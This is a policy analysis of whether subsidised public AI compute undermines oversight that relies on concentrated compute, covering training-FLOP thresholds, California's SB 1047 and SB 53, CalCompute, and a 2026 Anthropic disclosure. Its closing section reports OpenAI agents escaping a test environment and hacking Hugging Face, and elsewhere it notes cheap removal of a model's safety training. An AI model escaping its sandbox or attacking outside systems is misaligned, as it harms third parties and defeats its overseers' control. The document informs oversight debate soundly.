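# Public access to AI computing power and oversight that depends on its concentration

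## Why governments both subsidise computing power and use it for oversight

Training and running AI models takes computing power, or compute, which specialised chips in data centres supply. Through public compute programmes, governments subsidise access for universities, small firms and public bodies because a few large companies hold most of the compute. Governments also use compute for oversight, through reporting laws, export controls and proposed identity checks on cloud customers. These measures all rely on the fact that few organisations have enough compute to build the most capable AI, so subsidies that spread compute more widely work against them. How much the two policies conflict depends on how much compute the programmes give out, what people do with it, and whether anyone responsible for safety can see how it is used.

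### How to count compute

Engineers count compute in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. Each is a single arithmetic step by a chip, such as multiplying two numbers. An AI model consists largely of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, chips feed the model text in short pieces called tokens, have it predict what comes next, and adjust the parameters to make its predictions slightly better. Inference is when the finished model is used, for example to answer questions or write code.

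For language models, a rule of thumb gives the size of a training run:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, every parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, which makes two operations. Working out how to change the parameters afterwards takes about four more. (In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only those count.)

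Take a model with 10 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of training text. The rule gives 6 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹², or 1.2 × 10²³ operations. That is about one eight-hundredth of 10²⁶, the total above which California's SB 53 treats a model as a frontier model. To turn operations into chips, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, assume that an Nvidia H100, a common data-centre AI chip, manages 30 per cent of its peak of 990 trillion operations a second. At that rate a thousand H100s would finish the example in under five days. They would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. At the rental price in the same calculation, $5.60 per chip-hour, the small run costs about $630,000 and the large one about $520 million. (The paper's own figure for 10²⁶ operations is "no less than $100 million", but the sum behind it is for GPT-4,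 which took about a fifth as many.)

Training a model takes far more operations than producing a single answer, but users ask for many answers. Amazon's cloud business has estimated that inference, the work of producing those answers, makes up 90 per cent of its machine-learning work, and Google's figure for 2019 to 2021 was 60 per cent. Regulators have still mostly focused on training. A large training run uses thousands of connected chips for months, whereas anyone with a copy of the finished model can run it on a few dozen chips or fewer, almost anywhere.

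### Why compute suits oversight

Sastry and colleagues, nineteen authors from universities, research institutes and OpenAI, compare compute with the data, algorithms and skilled people that AI developers also need. They find four properties that make compute easier to govern than the others.

Computing power is detectable because large AI clusters are big and use a lot of electricity. In 2024 a large cluster held tens of thousands of chips and drew as much electricity as tens of thousands of American homes. One estimate put the number of data centres above 100 megawatts at only about 140 worldwide in 2023. Computing power is also excludable, since whoever holds a chip can cut a user off, whereas anyone can keep copying an algorithm once it is published. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and multiply by their speed, but has no such measure for a research team's talent.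 Finally, its supply chain is concentrated, with one to three firms dominating several of the steps.

The first of these properties is limited, because a regulator who finds a data centre on a satellite image still does not know what its customers run there. To learn that, the regulator needs reports from the owner, which raise questions of privacy and trade secrets.

The paper then describes three ways governments could use these properties. They could gain visibility, meaning knowledge of who develops and uses advanced AI. They could enforce rules, for instance by having a cloud company cut off an offender. And they could change the allocation of compute, giving some projects more and others less. Subsidy is a form of allocation, and the paper's standard example is a government handing out time on its own supercomputers. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, in which Heim, Anderljung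 and colleagues briefly summarise the paper, covers both directions in one phrase, "subsidise or limit access".

Subsidising compute and using it for oversight are policies from the same framework, in which a subsidy can itself be a safety measure. Sastry and colleagues suggest giving compute early to defensive work, such as AI for cybersecurity or for protection against biological threats, so that defences are ready before attacks happen. They expect the overwhelming majority of academic and non-profit users to do useful work, but note that badly supervised science funding has paid for unjustifiably risky research in other fields, and conclude that subsidised compute needs oversight too. They give this warning in a single footnote, where they do not specify who would do the overseeing.

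### Three kinds of concentration

"Concentrated" AI compute may mean that few firms make the chips, few rent them out, or few use enough of them to train a frontier model. Each oversight scheme relies most on one of these facts, and a public programme affects some of them more than others.

The AI supply chain is most concentrated in chip-making. ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of the lithography machines used to produce the most advanced chips. Sastry and colleagues give figures from 2020 to 2023 in which TSMC of Taiwan had about 90 per cent of advanced contract chip-making and Nvidia had more than 90 per cent of the design of data-centre graphics chips. Google and Amazon now design their own AI chips, so Nvidia's share is a poor guide to the present, but those chips also depend on very few factories. Export controls need this kind of concentration, as would an international registry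 of AI chips or limits built into the hardware.

Public programmes barely reduce the concentration of chip supply, because university supercomputers and commercial data centres mostly use chips from the same makers. The exceptions are programmes that also fund rival hardware. *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (Davies and Vipra, 2024) lists two: China's state-run data centres, which favour domestic chips, and the European Union's processor initiative. If those succeed, chip supply will become less concentrated.

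Cloud provision is less concentrated. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) gives Amazon, Microsoft and Google a combined 63 per cent of business spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, up from 62 per cent a year earlier and 61 per cent the year before that. TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* lists fourth-quarter shares of 28 per cent for Amazon, 21 for Microsoft and 14 for Google, which also add up to 63. The most recent combined figure, from CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*, is 67 per cent for the second quarter of 2026, but it probably does not mark a rise. CRN seems to measure the market differently, since its *Global Cloud Market Share Q4 2025; Google Grows, AWS’ Lead Narrows* gives 68 per cent for the fourth quarter of 2025.

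These figures cover all cloud spending, including web hosting and databases, so they are only a rough guide to AI. The fastest-growing smaller providers specialise in AI or have invested heavily in it. CoreWeave, which had almost no cloud revenue two years earlier, took in more than $1.5 billion in the last quarter of 2025 and entered the top ten. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks on who is renting chips depend on cloud providers, as do reports of unusually large computing jobs. A rule that covered only the three largest providers would miss about a third of the market, including firms whose main business is renting out AI chips.

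The design of a subsidy affects how many computing providers a regulator has to watch. Vouchers for commercial clouds send new customers to existing providers, whereas a publicly owned supercomputer adds a new provider.

Finally, Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that if progress keeps depending on ever larger training runs, international oversight can concentrate on the five to ten biggest developers. Belfield expected a leading run in 2030 to need about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, five gigawatts of power and cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars, which no university or start-up could raise. Training-compute thresholds, which oblige a developer to report a run above a certain size or to share safety tests, depend on the largest runs being limited to a few companies.

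Belfield also acknowledges that better algorithms, training spread over many sites, or an end to the returns from scale would undo the premise. Better algorithms are already having an effect, with Sastry and colleagues noting that a given level of performance takes fewer operations to reach each year. Heim and colleagues argue that although this efficiency makes any given capability cheaper, the firms with the most compute benefit from it too, so the best models should still come from a few developers. That protects oversight of the leading developers, but it does much less to control a fixed capability, such as help with designing a pathogen, which more people can afford to reproduce every year.

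### The case for wider access

Advocates of public compute start from a gap that researchers call the compute divide. In Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz and colleagues estimated that companies' share of the world's AI supercomputing rose from about 40 per cent in 2019 to about 80 per cent in 2025, while the share held by governments and universities fell from more than half to about a fifth. The sample covers perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of that capacity, so the direction of the change is more certain than the exact shares.

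The fullest account of why public access to computing power matters is *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of data and AI. It draws on interviews with more than twenty policymakers and experts. It reports that universities cannot do much of the research that needs large models, and that their staff leave for companies that can, so fewer people outside industry can check what the companies claim. Work without an obvious buyer, including some research on AI safety, may not happen. Small firms cannot enter the market, and governments worry about depending on foreign suppliers for sensitive uses.

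One argument for subsidising computing power is that it can improve oversight. If the only people able to study large models work for the companies that sell them, a regulator has no independent experts to consult. Sitaraman and Pascal (2024), in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, published by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, argue that government needs its own experts too. They want publicly owned data centres and models, technical staff on the public payroll, and rules for private AI firms like those for electricity or railways. They believe that officials who build AI would also be better judges of what contractors offer, and that taking even remote catastrophic risks seriously means the government should be at the forefront of safety research.

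Both groups also fear that public money will strengthen the companies it was meant to counterbalance. In *The Global Rise of Public AI*, Sitaraman and Parek (2025) compare programmes in nine jurisdictions. They say the quickest way for a state to get compute is to buy or accept it from private providers, but that this leaves the state dependent on those providers and less able to understand the technology, and may entrench firms that already dominate the market. Davies and Vipra say much the same of vouchers, and warn more generally of "value capture", in which private companies get most of the benefit of public spending.

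Advocates of public access tend to like one form of subsidy least: credits for the big cloud providers. These credits entrench the providers, which harms competition but helps regulators, who can keep overseeing computing power through the same few companies. Many advocates prefer publicly owned machines, which add providers that existing oversight schemes may not cover.

Large-scale public compute also faces practical objections. Governments struggle to match what AI companies pay their engineers. A public copy of the whole industry, from data centres to leading models, would cost more than most states would spend, and its chips would age quickly. Davies and Vipra also point to the demand for water and electricity. These objections give reason to doubt that governments can close the divide, but they carry less weight against modest programmes. In the same interviews, most researchers and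 start-ups turned out to need only small clusters of chips for development work, far below the scale of a leading company.

### The case against chokepoints

Some critics think governments should not rely on scarce compute at all. The Cairo Review's 2025 essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how a general concern about AI misuse became an American policy of denying advanced chips to China. It puts the cost to the chip industry and its suppliers at hundreds of billions of dollars. It also notes that China responded by restricting rare earths, and that Huawei and others are trying to build a supply chain without American involvement. DeepSeek produced strong models despite the controls. Above all, the essay argues that a worldwide safety regime needs China's cooperation, and that the controls have made this much harder to get.

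The argument about incentives seems right, and Sastry and colleagues also argue that a buyer refused by one supplier will pay to create another. If so, using the chip chokepoint weakens it. But nearly all the essay's evidence concerns export controls. A law that requires domestic companies to report large training runs doesn't deny anyone chips or give foreign governments a reason to build their own factories.

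Sastry and colleagues collect critics' objections to reporting and licensing. Records of who trains what would attract spies. Licences could shut out new competitors and give large firms rules they helped to write. An authority that decides who may use large amounts of compute could favour its friends or silence its opponents, and attackers could target a remote off-switch in every chip. The paper's main remedy is to exempt small users and consumer hardware and monitor only industrial-scale compute. This is sensible, and it would also leave most recipients of public compute outside the scheme.

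Heim has described oversight through computing power as possibly temporary. In *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, a 2023 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he and Rob Wiblin discuss a future in which better algorithms let people train dangerous models on ordinary machines, which would be impractical and invasive to track. On that view, chokepoints make oversight possible for a limited time, and a subsidy that weakened them would matter mainly because it shortened that time.

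### The conflict as an argument

The worry about subsidy and oversight can be set out in a few steps:

1. Regulators who oversee AI through compute do so by watching a small number of chip makers, cloud providers and developers.
2. Public compute programmes add developers who can do capable AI work, and sometimes add providers as well.
3. The more developers and providers there are, the more of them regulators will fail to see.
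4. So public compute programmes weaken oversight.

Each step of the argument is plausible, but the programmes may not add any users who matter for oversight, and a larger number of users may not be harder to monitor.

There is strong reason to doubt that public grants of computing power are large enough for frontier training. Sitaraman and Pascal, who want far more public AI, call the American research resource small-scale. A grant of a thousand H100s for a month would allow about 8 × 10²³ operations, less than a hundredth of 10²⁶, which is too few for the recipient to join Belfield's five to ten companies.

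Some smaller training runs also raise security concerns. The 2023 American executive order that introduced the 10²⁶ threshold, since revoked, set a lower one of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because such models might help someone design a weapon. The ten-billion-parameter model in the example above would have passed the lower threshold in five days on a thousand chips if its data had been biological. Modifying an existing model takes even less computing power. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), with one graphics chip and $200. Public allocations easily cover such work, but anyone with a credit card can also rent enough computing power from a commercial cloud. The subsidy therefore adds only users who could not otherwise have paid, and there are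 hardly any of them for the cheapest and most worrying modifications.

Commercial cloud providers know little about what their customers do with computing power. In the interview, Heim gives the example of Netflix, which runs on Amazon's data centres even though Amazon sells a rival video service. Netflix can do this because Amazon cannot see into its work. The provider does know how many chips a customer used and for how long, because it has to send a bill. Public programmes usually require an application with the applicant's name, institution and research plan, and grant a set amount of compute for a set time. Davies and Vipra found that some programmes also attach conditions on development practices and safety, though the most common requirements were to publish the research openly or to adopt a particular licence. A regulator with access to these records could know more about a doctoral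 student's project than about a run a thousand times larger on a private cloud.

That depends on the files reaching a regulator. A panel that scores proposals for scientific merit has no special reason to ask what the finished model could do, and the office that hands out computing time may have no dealings with the body that tests AI for danger. Open publication lets anyone read how a researcher built a model, but if the researcher also releases the parameters, anyone can run or retrain the model on a few rented chips, where neither the programme nor the regulator can see it.

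## California's SB 53: a reporting threshold and a public computing cluster in one law

The California legislature has twice passed a bill that combines oversight of large training runs with a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced both. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), and signed the second, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), on 29 September 2025. The plan for CalCompute barely changed between them, but the second bill contains much less oversight and omits the first bill's rules for companies that rent out computing power.

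### What the vetoed bill combined

SB 1047 began with a finding that the state should guard against the most severe risks of AI and make compute accessible to "academic researchers and startups, in addition to large companies". To meet those aims, the bill included a threshold, customer checks and a public cluster.

Until 2027, a model would have counted as a "covered model" if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Fine-tuning a covered model, which means training it further on new data, would have produced a new covered model only if it took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Before training began, the developer would have needed a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down. Later, the developer would also have needed yearly outside audits and would have had to report safety incidents to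 the state's Attorney General within 72 hours.

The customer checks would have required operators of computing clusters to act when a customer used enough compute to train a covered model. The operator would have had to find out who the customer was, how they were paying and what their business purpose was, and then assess whether they meant to train such a model. It would also have had to keep records for seven years, show them to the Attorney General on request, and be able to shut down the customer's computers. Fines would have started at up to $50,000 and could have reached $10 million for a group of related violations.

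An installation counted as a cluster only if its theoretical maximum was at least 10²⁰ operations a second. That is about 100,000 chips at the H100 speed that Sastry and colleagues use, or fewer if the operator counts faster, less precise arithmetic. Running at 30 per cent of its peak, such a cluster reaches 10²⁶ operations in under six weeks. Ten thousand H100s would take about 13 months, and their operator would not have had to check anyone.

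The bill's third element, CalCompute, was to be a publicly owned cloud, and the customer checks probably would not have applied to it. The bill required these checks of "a person that operates a computing cluster", and it defined a person through a list of private bodies that ended with "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert". Yet it called for reasonable efforts to place CalCompute within the University of California, a public institution. On the most natural reading, Amazon would have had to ask its largest customers what they were training, while the operator of the state's own cluster would not. In practice this might not have mattered, since a public cluster of 100,000 H100s was unlikely.

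### What SB 53 kept

SB 53 keeps the 10²⁶ threshold and CalCompute. It drops the audits, the shutdown requirement, and the customer checks, though federal officials have proposed customer checks of their own. The law follows recommendations from a group of experts that Newsom set up after the veto, according to *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53* (2025), a press release from the Economic Security Project, an advocacy group whose affiliate co-sponsored the bill.

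Without customer checks, the state depends on developers and their employees to tell it about a large training run. A cloud company that rents out 50,000 chips for three months has no duty under SB 53 to ask why the customer wants them.

SB 53 also has no cost test, whereas SB 1047 would have exempted any training run that cost less than $100 million, however many operations it used. SB 53's threshold depends only on the number of operations, so as chips get cheaper it will cover organisations with less money. If the threshold stays the same, these could eventually include universities.

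### Who counts as a frontier developer

The California Legislature applied the frontier-model threshold only to foundation models, meaning general-purpose models trained on broad data. The computing total includes operations from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training in which the model gets rewards for good results) or other material modification by the developer. A foundation model that uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations in the original run and 2 × 10²⁵ in reinforcement learning is therefore a frontier model, because its total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ exceeds the threshold.

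A frontier developer is a person who has trained or begun to train a frontier model and has used or intends to use that much compute. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

SB 53's definition of a developer seems not to cover most uses of a public cluster. Suppose a company spends 2 × 10²⁶ operations training an open-weight model, and a university group downloads it and fine-tunes it with 10²² more. The group now has a model about as capable as the company's, perhaps with its safety training removed. But the group hasn't used 10²⁶ operations itself, so it probably isn't a frontier developer. SB 1047 would also have let the group modify the model without taking on a developer's duties, because its fine-tuning threshold was 3,000 times higher than the 10²² operations the group used.

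### Duties and penalties

Some of SB 53's duties apply to every frontier developer, and others only to large ones.

| | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers, in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | Publish a transparency report with the developer's website, a means of contact, the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions | Add summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and other steps taken under the safety framework |
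| Safety framework | No duty | Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and review it every year |
| Internal use of models | No duty | Send summaries of risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | Report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | No further duty |
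| Public statements | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Make none about compliance with the framework |
| Employees | Do not silence or punish safety staff who report serious dangers or violations | Run an anonymous internal reporting channel |
| Civil penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. Most types of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as an injury after someone steals a model's parameters.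 A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring also counts, even without harm, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, and the maximum is small compared with the cost of a frontier training run. Under SB 1047, the penalty for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the training compute, or about $52 million for the $520 million run worked out earlier. Smaller frontier developers face no civil penalty under SB 53, although an employee who suffers retaliation can sue them and recover legal fees.

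The California Legislature said this lighter treatment was meant to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". That reason fits companies whose models fall under the threshold, but it applies less well to a start-up that has little revenue but enough investors' money for a training run above 10²⁶ operations. Such a start-up's model is at the frontier by the law's own measure. The legislature also found that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need further legislation.

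Another weakness of the transparency report is that developers do not have to state how many operations they used. Even if every developer meets the requirements, the public and the state may not learn the number that determines who must comply.

### The plan for CalCompute

SB 53 creates a consortium within the state's Government Operations Agency to design a public computing cluster, CalCompute, but does not itself build it. The cluster is meant to advance "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable" AI by supporting research that benefits the public and expanding access to compute. It must include a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform" and the staff to run it and help people use it. As in SB 1047, the preferred host is the University of California, which could accept private donations for the cluster. The law sets no size or budget.

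Supporters wanted CalCompute to reduce the dominance of the largest cloud companies. The Economic Security Project hoped it would "dilute this concentrated market". The group's president, Natalie Foster, had argued for reviving the idea in CalMatters' *If California actually wants to lead on AI*, published after the veto. She compared CalCompute to the US Postal Service and said it would complement private providers rather than replace them. She wanted it to serve entrepreneurs as well as researchers and government agencies.

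Adding another cloud provider would have mattered more under SB 1047, which relied on cluster operators to identify large customers. SB 53 regulates developers wherever they train, so another provider does not directly weaken it. State ownership of CalCompute does not help oversight either, because SB 53 gives the cluster no reporting duties.

The consortium has 14 unpaid members. The Secretary of Government Operations appoints four from universities and national laboratories and four experts in technology and AI. The Speaker of the Assembly appoints three from labour organisations, and the Senate Rules Committee three from groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates. By 1 January 2027 the agency must send the legislature the consortium's report, after which the consortium dissolves. The report has seven required elements:

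1. A survey of California's existing public, private and nonprofit cloud infrastructure.
2. The cost of building and maintaining CalCompute, and possible sources of money.
3. Its governance and operation.
4. Rules for its use, including a process for choosing which users and projects to support.
5. The state's technology workforce and fair ways to strengthen it.
6. Any proposed partnerships, contracts or licences with outside bodies, showing that they respect the ownership rules.
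7. Ways to give priority to current public-sector workers in creating and managing the cluster.

Safety screening would belong in the fourth element, but the law does not require any. A process that ranked projects only on scientific merit and public benefit would comply. The word "safe" in the cluster's purposes gives the consortium grounds to add safety screening, and one of its technical experts might press for it. But the law reserves no seat for the Office of Emergency Services or for anyone who works on AI safety. SB 1047's version of the consortium could include staff from other state departments "as necessary", and SB 53 removed that category.

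### A university that crosses the threshold

Suppose a team at the University of California trains a model on CalCompute using 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. This is unlikely to happen soon, because it would cost more than $600 million at the rental price used earlier, but it is a useful test of how the law's reporting threshold and public computing cluster fit together.

During training, the team would not have to tell the state anything, because SB 53 has no register of training runs. CalCompute's staff would know how many chips the team was using, but would have no duty to report it. If the team kept the finished model to itself, it would not have to publish a transparency report either, since that duty begins with deployment. Offering the model to outside users or posting its parameters for download counts as deployment, but sharing it with another laboratory mainly for development or evaluation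 does not.

The team would have to post the basic transparency report on its website at release. It would also have to report any critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it.

Whether the team had more than the basic duties would depend on revenue that has little to do with AI. A research group is normally part of its university, so the developer would be the University of California, which takes in tens of billions of dollars a year, much of it from hospitals. SB 53 does not define "gross revenues". If the term covers that income, the university is a large frontier developer, and the team would have to publish a safety framework, summarize its risk assessments and report regularly on internal use. The Attorney General could seek up to $1 million for each violation. A start-up with $20 million in revenue that did the same training run on the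 same machines would have only the basic duties, and would face no civil penalty for ignoring them.

All of this assumes that a public university is a "person", because SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person. SB 1047 defined the word in a way that left out the state's own institutions, but SB 53 does not define it. One could argue that the legislature dropped the definition because it no longer wanted to limit the law to private bodies, or equally that it never meant to regulate state institutions, since nothing in SB 53 mentions them. A court would have to decide. If public universities fall outside the law, the team could release its model without publishing a transparency report, and could have a critical safety incident without reporting it. The status of a private university such as Stanford is not in doubt.

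The consortium could avoid the problem by recommending that CalCompute's users accept reporting duties as a condition of access, whatever their legal status.

### No money for the consortium

The CalCompute section takes effect only once the legislature appropriates money for it. In May 2026 the UC CalCompute Coalition, an advocacy group, reported that nobody had yet appointed the consortium's members, because appointments required an appropriation.

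The 2026–27 budget does not appear to have changed this. The Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026), for a hearing on 23 April, listed a request from the Department of Technology for work on SB 53, but no CalCompute item under the Government Operations Agency. The department's job under SB 53 is to review the law's definitions, so the request was presumably for the oversight half. The main budget became law on 29 June, according to LegiScan's *CA AB109* (2026). The State of California's *General Government and Statewide Issues* (2026), a summary of general government spending, includes $1 million to expand Poppy, an AI assistant for state employees, and $400,000 a year to promote industries such as AI, but does not mention CalCompute.

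The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 113* (2026) amended the budget and became law on 18 September, according to CalMatters' *AB 113* (2026). One amended item gives the Government Operations Agency $17 million, all of it for organisations and programmes other than the public computing cluster, such as a policy fellowship and a community foundation. A budget of this size could still include a small sum for the cluster elsewhere, but there is no sign of one.

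In August 2026, California's list of reports owed to the legislature, *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, showed that the CalCompute framework was due on 1 January 2027 and had not been filed. The consortium has no money or known members, so it is very unlikely to meet that date.

A nonprofit that calls itself CalCompute, and appears to be the same group as the coalition, has asked donors for about $14,000 to write its own version of the report. It plans to examine whether people could use the cluster maliciously and what safeguards should apply to their work, which the official consortium is not required to do. The nonprofit is not a government agency, and its report would not fulfil the agency's duty.

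A CalMatters article published by inewsource in November 2026 reported that the University of California was considering its own AI infrastructure but had made no formal proposal. The state's community colleges were asking for $21 million for a more independent AI network. If projects like these go ahead outside SB 53's CalCompute section, they will not need a consortium's report on who may use them.

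### The review due on the same day

The Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, and recommend whether to update "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It could use these reviews to address the status of universities and whether the threshold of 10²⁶ operations still captures the leading models. Any change would need a new law, because the department can only make recommendations. SB 1047 would have let the Government Operations Agency change the number of operations by regulation, with the approval of a new expert board.

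Among other things, the department must consider how far parties other than the developer can verify whether a person or model is covered. This is currently difficult because the developer and its cloud provider keep the figures needed to calculate a run's total computing power in private records. SB 1047 would have given the Attorney General access to some of the provider's records. A public operator would hold these records for CalCompute, so a university's run there would be easier to verify than a company's run in its own data centre.

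The Department of Technology, which reviews the threshold, and the consortium designing the cluster are both under the Government Operations Agency. That would make it easy for them to agree on what usage records to keep and who should see them, but SB 53 does not require them to consult each other.

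## Claude models trained below the 10^26 threshold

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. California's SB 53 treats a model as a frontier model only above 10²⁶ operations, so its definition leaves out some of the models it would most be expected to cover. The disclosure also matters for public compute, because a leading model that takes less compute could be trained on a smaller cluster.

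### What Anthropic disclosed

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that many of the year's Claude models used "considerably less" than 10²⁶ operations. He was responding to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who in November had published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models and proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on it. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures and added that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high.

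Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its chief architect, posted the same information on X. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, McCandlish also confirmed that the count includes reinforcement learning. SB 53 counts both reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, so Anthropic's total should be close to the total under the law.

Anthropic did not name the models, and "most" leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of training runs from public information, replied to backslashN that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. Nesov had earlier estimated that the Opus 4 models used about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, but now thinks several of them used fewer than 10²⁶. Even careful outside estimates can therefore be wrong by a factor of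 three or more, which is enough to change whether a law appears to apply to a model.

If Nesov is right about Fable, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under SB 53, because one run above the threshold is enough. It would need a safety framework, but it would not have to publish transparency reports for its smaller models. A company that kept every run below 10²⁶ would have none of these duties, however capable its models were.

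Anthropic itself has asked for a lower threshold. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure, says the company made the request in June 2026 and prefers 10²⁵ for large developers, the figure the European Union's AI Act also uses. The request is more credible because the lower threshold would cover more of Anthropic's own models.

The law was already under pressure because, earlier in 2026, OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. State officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), published by the news site Mission Local. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin,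 2026).

An incident can fall outside SB 53 because the model was trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations or because the event does not fit the law's list of critical safety incidents, most of which require actual harm such as an injury. A hack that hurt nobody could therefore fall outside the law even if the model was above the threshold, and lowering the threshold would not guarantee that a similar incident is reported.

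### Why the same capability takes fewer operations each year

Algorithmic efficiency is the capability that a training method yields per operation. It improves when researchers find better model designs, training data or ways of adjusting the parameters. For example, some recent models divide many of their parameters into 256 small groups called experts and use only eight of them, plus one that is always on, for each piece of text. The number of training operations depends on the parameters in use, so these models need far fewer operations at each step than they would if they used all their parameters.

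*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two.

Other researchers have argued that progress has been much slower, partly based on experiments that removed improvements one at a time to measure each one's contribution. A LessWrong comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, objects that those experiments covered six improvements, while the field has produced more than forty. It estimates that one of the omitted improvements, a newer method of updating parameters called Muon, gives about a twofold gain. This is a fair criticism of the low estimates, but it does not establish a high one, since gains measured separately may not multiply when a developer combines them.

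Kaplan's correction suggests that efficiency may have improved faster than outsiders thought. Researchers usually estimate efficiency by comparing models' capabilities with the compute they seem to have used. If researchers overestimated compute by more for recent models than for older ones, they also underestimated how much efficiency had improved.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed OpenAI's data on 13 models for the evaluation group METR. By its measure, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. Anthropic's loss also fell more steeply in 2026, according to figures from 凤凰网: 0.279 for three successive models between June 2024 and February 2025, 0.250 for a model from April 2026, 0.237 for Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for an unreleased model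 from November.

Normally each further cut in loss takes several times more compute than the one before. A developer that cuts loss faster while keeping most of its models under 10²⁶ operations has probably found better methods or data. This inference is weaker for the models with the lowest loss, which may be the ones that exceeded the threshold. A given fall in loss also doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in ability, and progress on the broad capability scores that METR looked at did not speed up as much as the fall in loss did.

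### What a public cluster could train

A short formula links operations to time:

training time = operations ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a real training run achieves. At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster of 5,000 H100-class chips, each with a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, performs about 5,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4, or 2 × 10¹⁸, operations a second. At that rate, a run of 10²⁵ operations takes 5 million seconds (about 58 days), and a run of 10²⁶ takes about 19 months. At the more cautious 30 per cent that Sastry and colleagues assumed, the times rise to 77 days and 25 months.

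At today's efficiency, a 5,000-chip cluster could in principle pass the threshold, but only if it did almost nothing else for a year and a half. As efficiency improves, training a model of the same capability takes fewer operations. The table starts with a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train and applies successive threefold efficiency gains, assuming 40 per cent utilisation.

| Total efficiency gain | Operations for the same capability | Time on 5,000 chips | Chips needed to finish in 90 days |
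|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 19 months | 32,000 |
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 6 months | 10,700 |
| Ninefold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 64 days | 3,600 |
| 27-fold | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 21 days | 1,200 |

At a rate of sixfold a year, a threefold gain takes a little over seven months and a 27-fold gain takes less than two years. The 27-fold gain reduces the cluster needed to reproduce the model in three months from 32,000 chips to 1,200, which is within the budget of a single research institution.

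Most users of a public cluster get only part of it. A project with 500 chips for six months can perform about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. That is no concern if dangerous capabilities start at 10²⁶. But if the compute needed to reproduce a given model falls sixfold a year, then in about two years the same grant would be enough to reproduce a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today, with no change to the size of the grant or the law.

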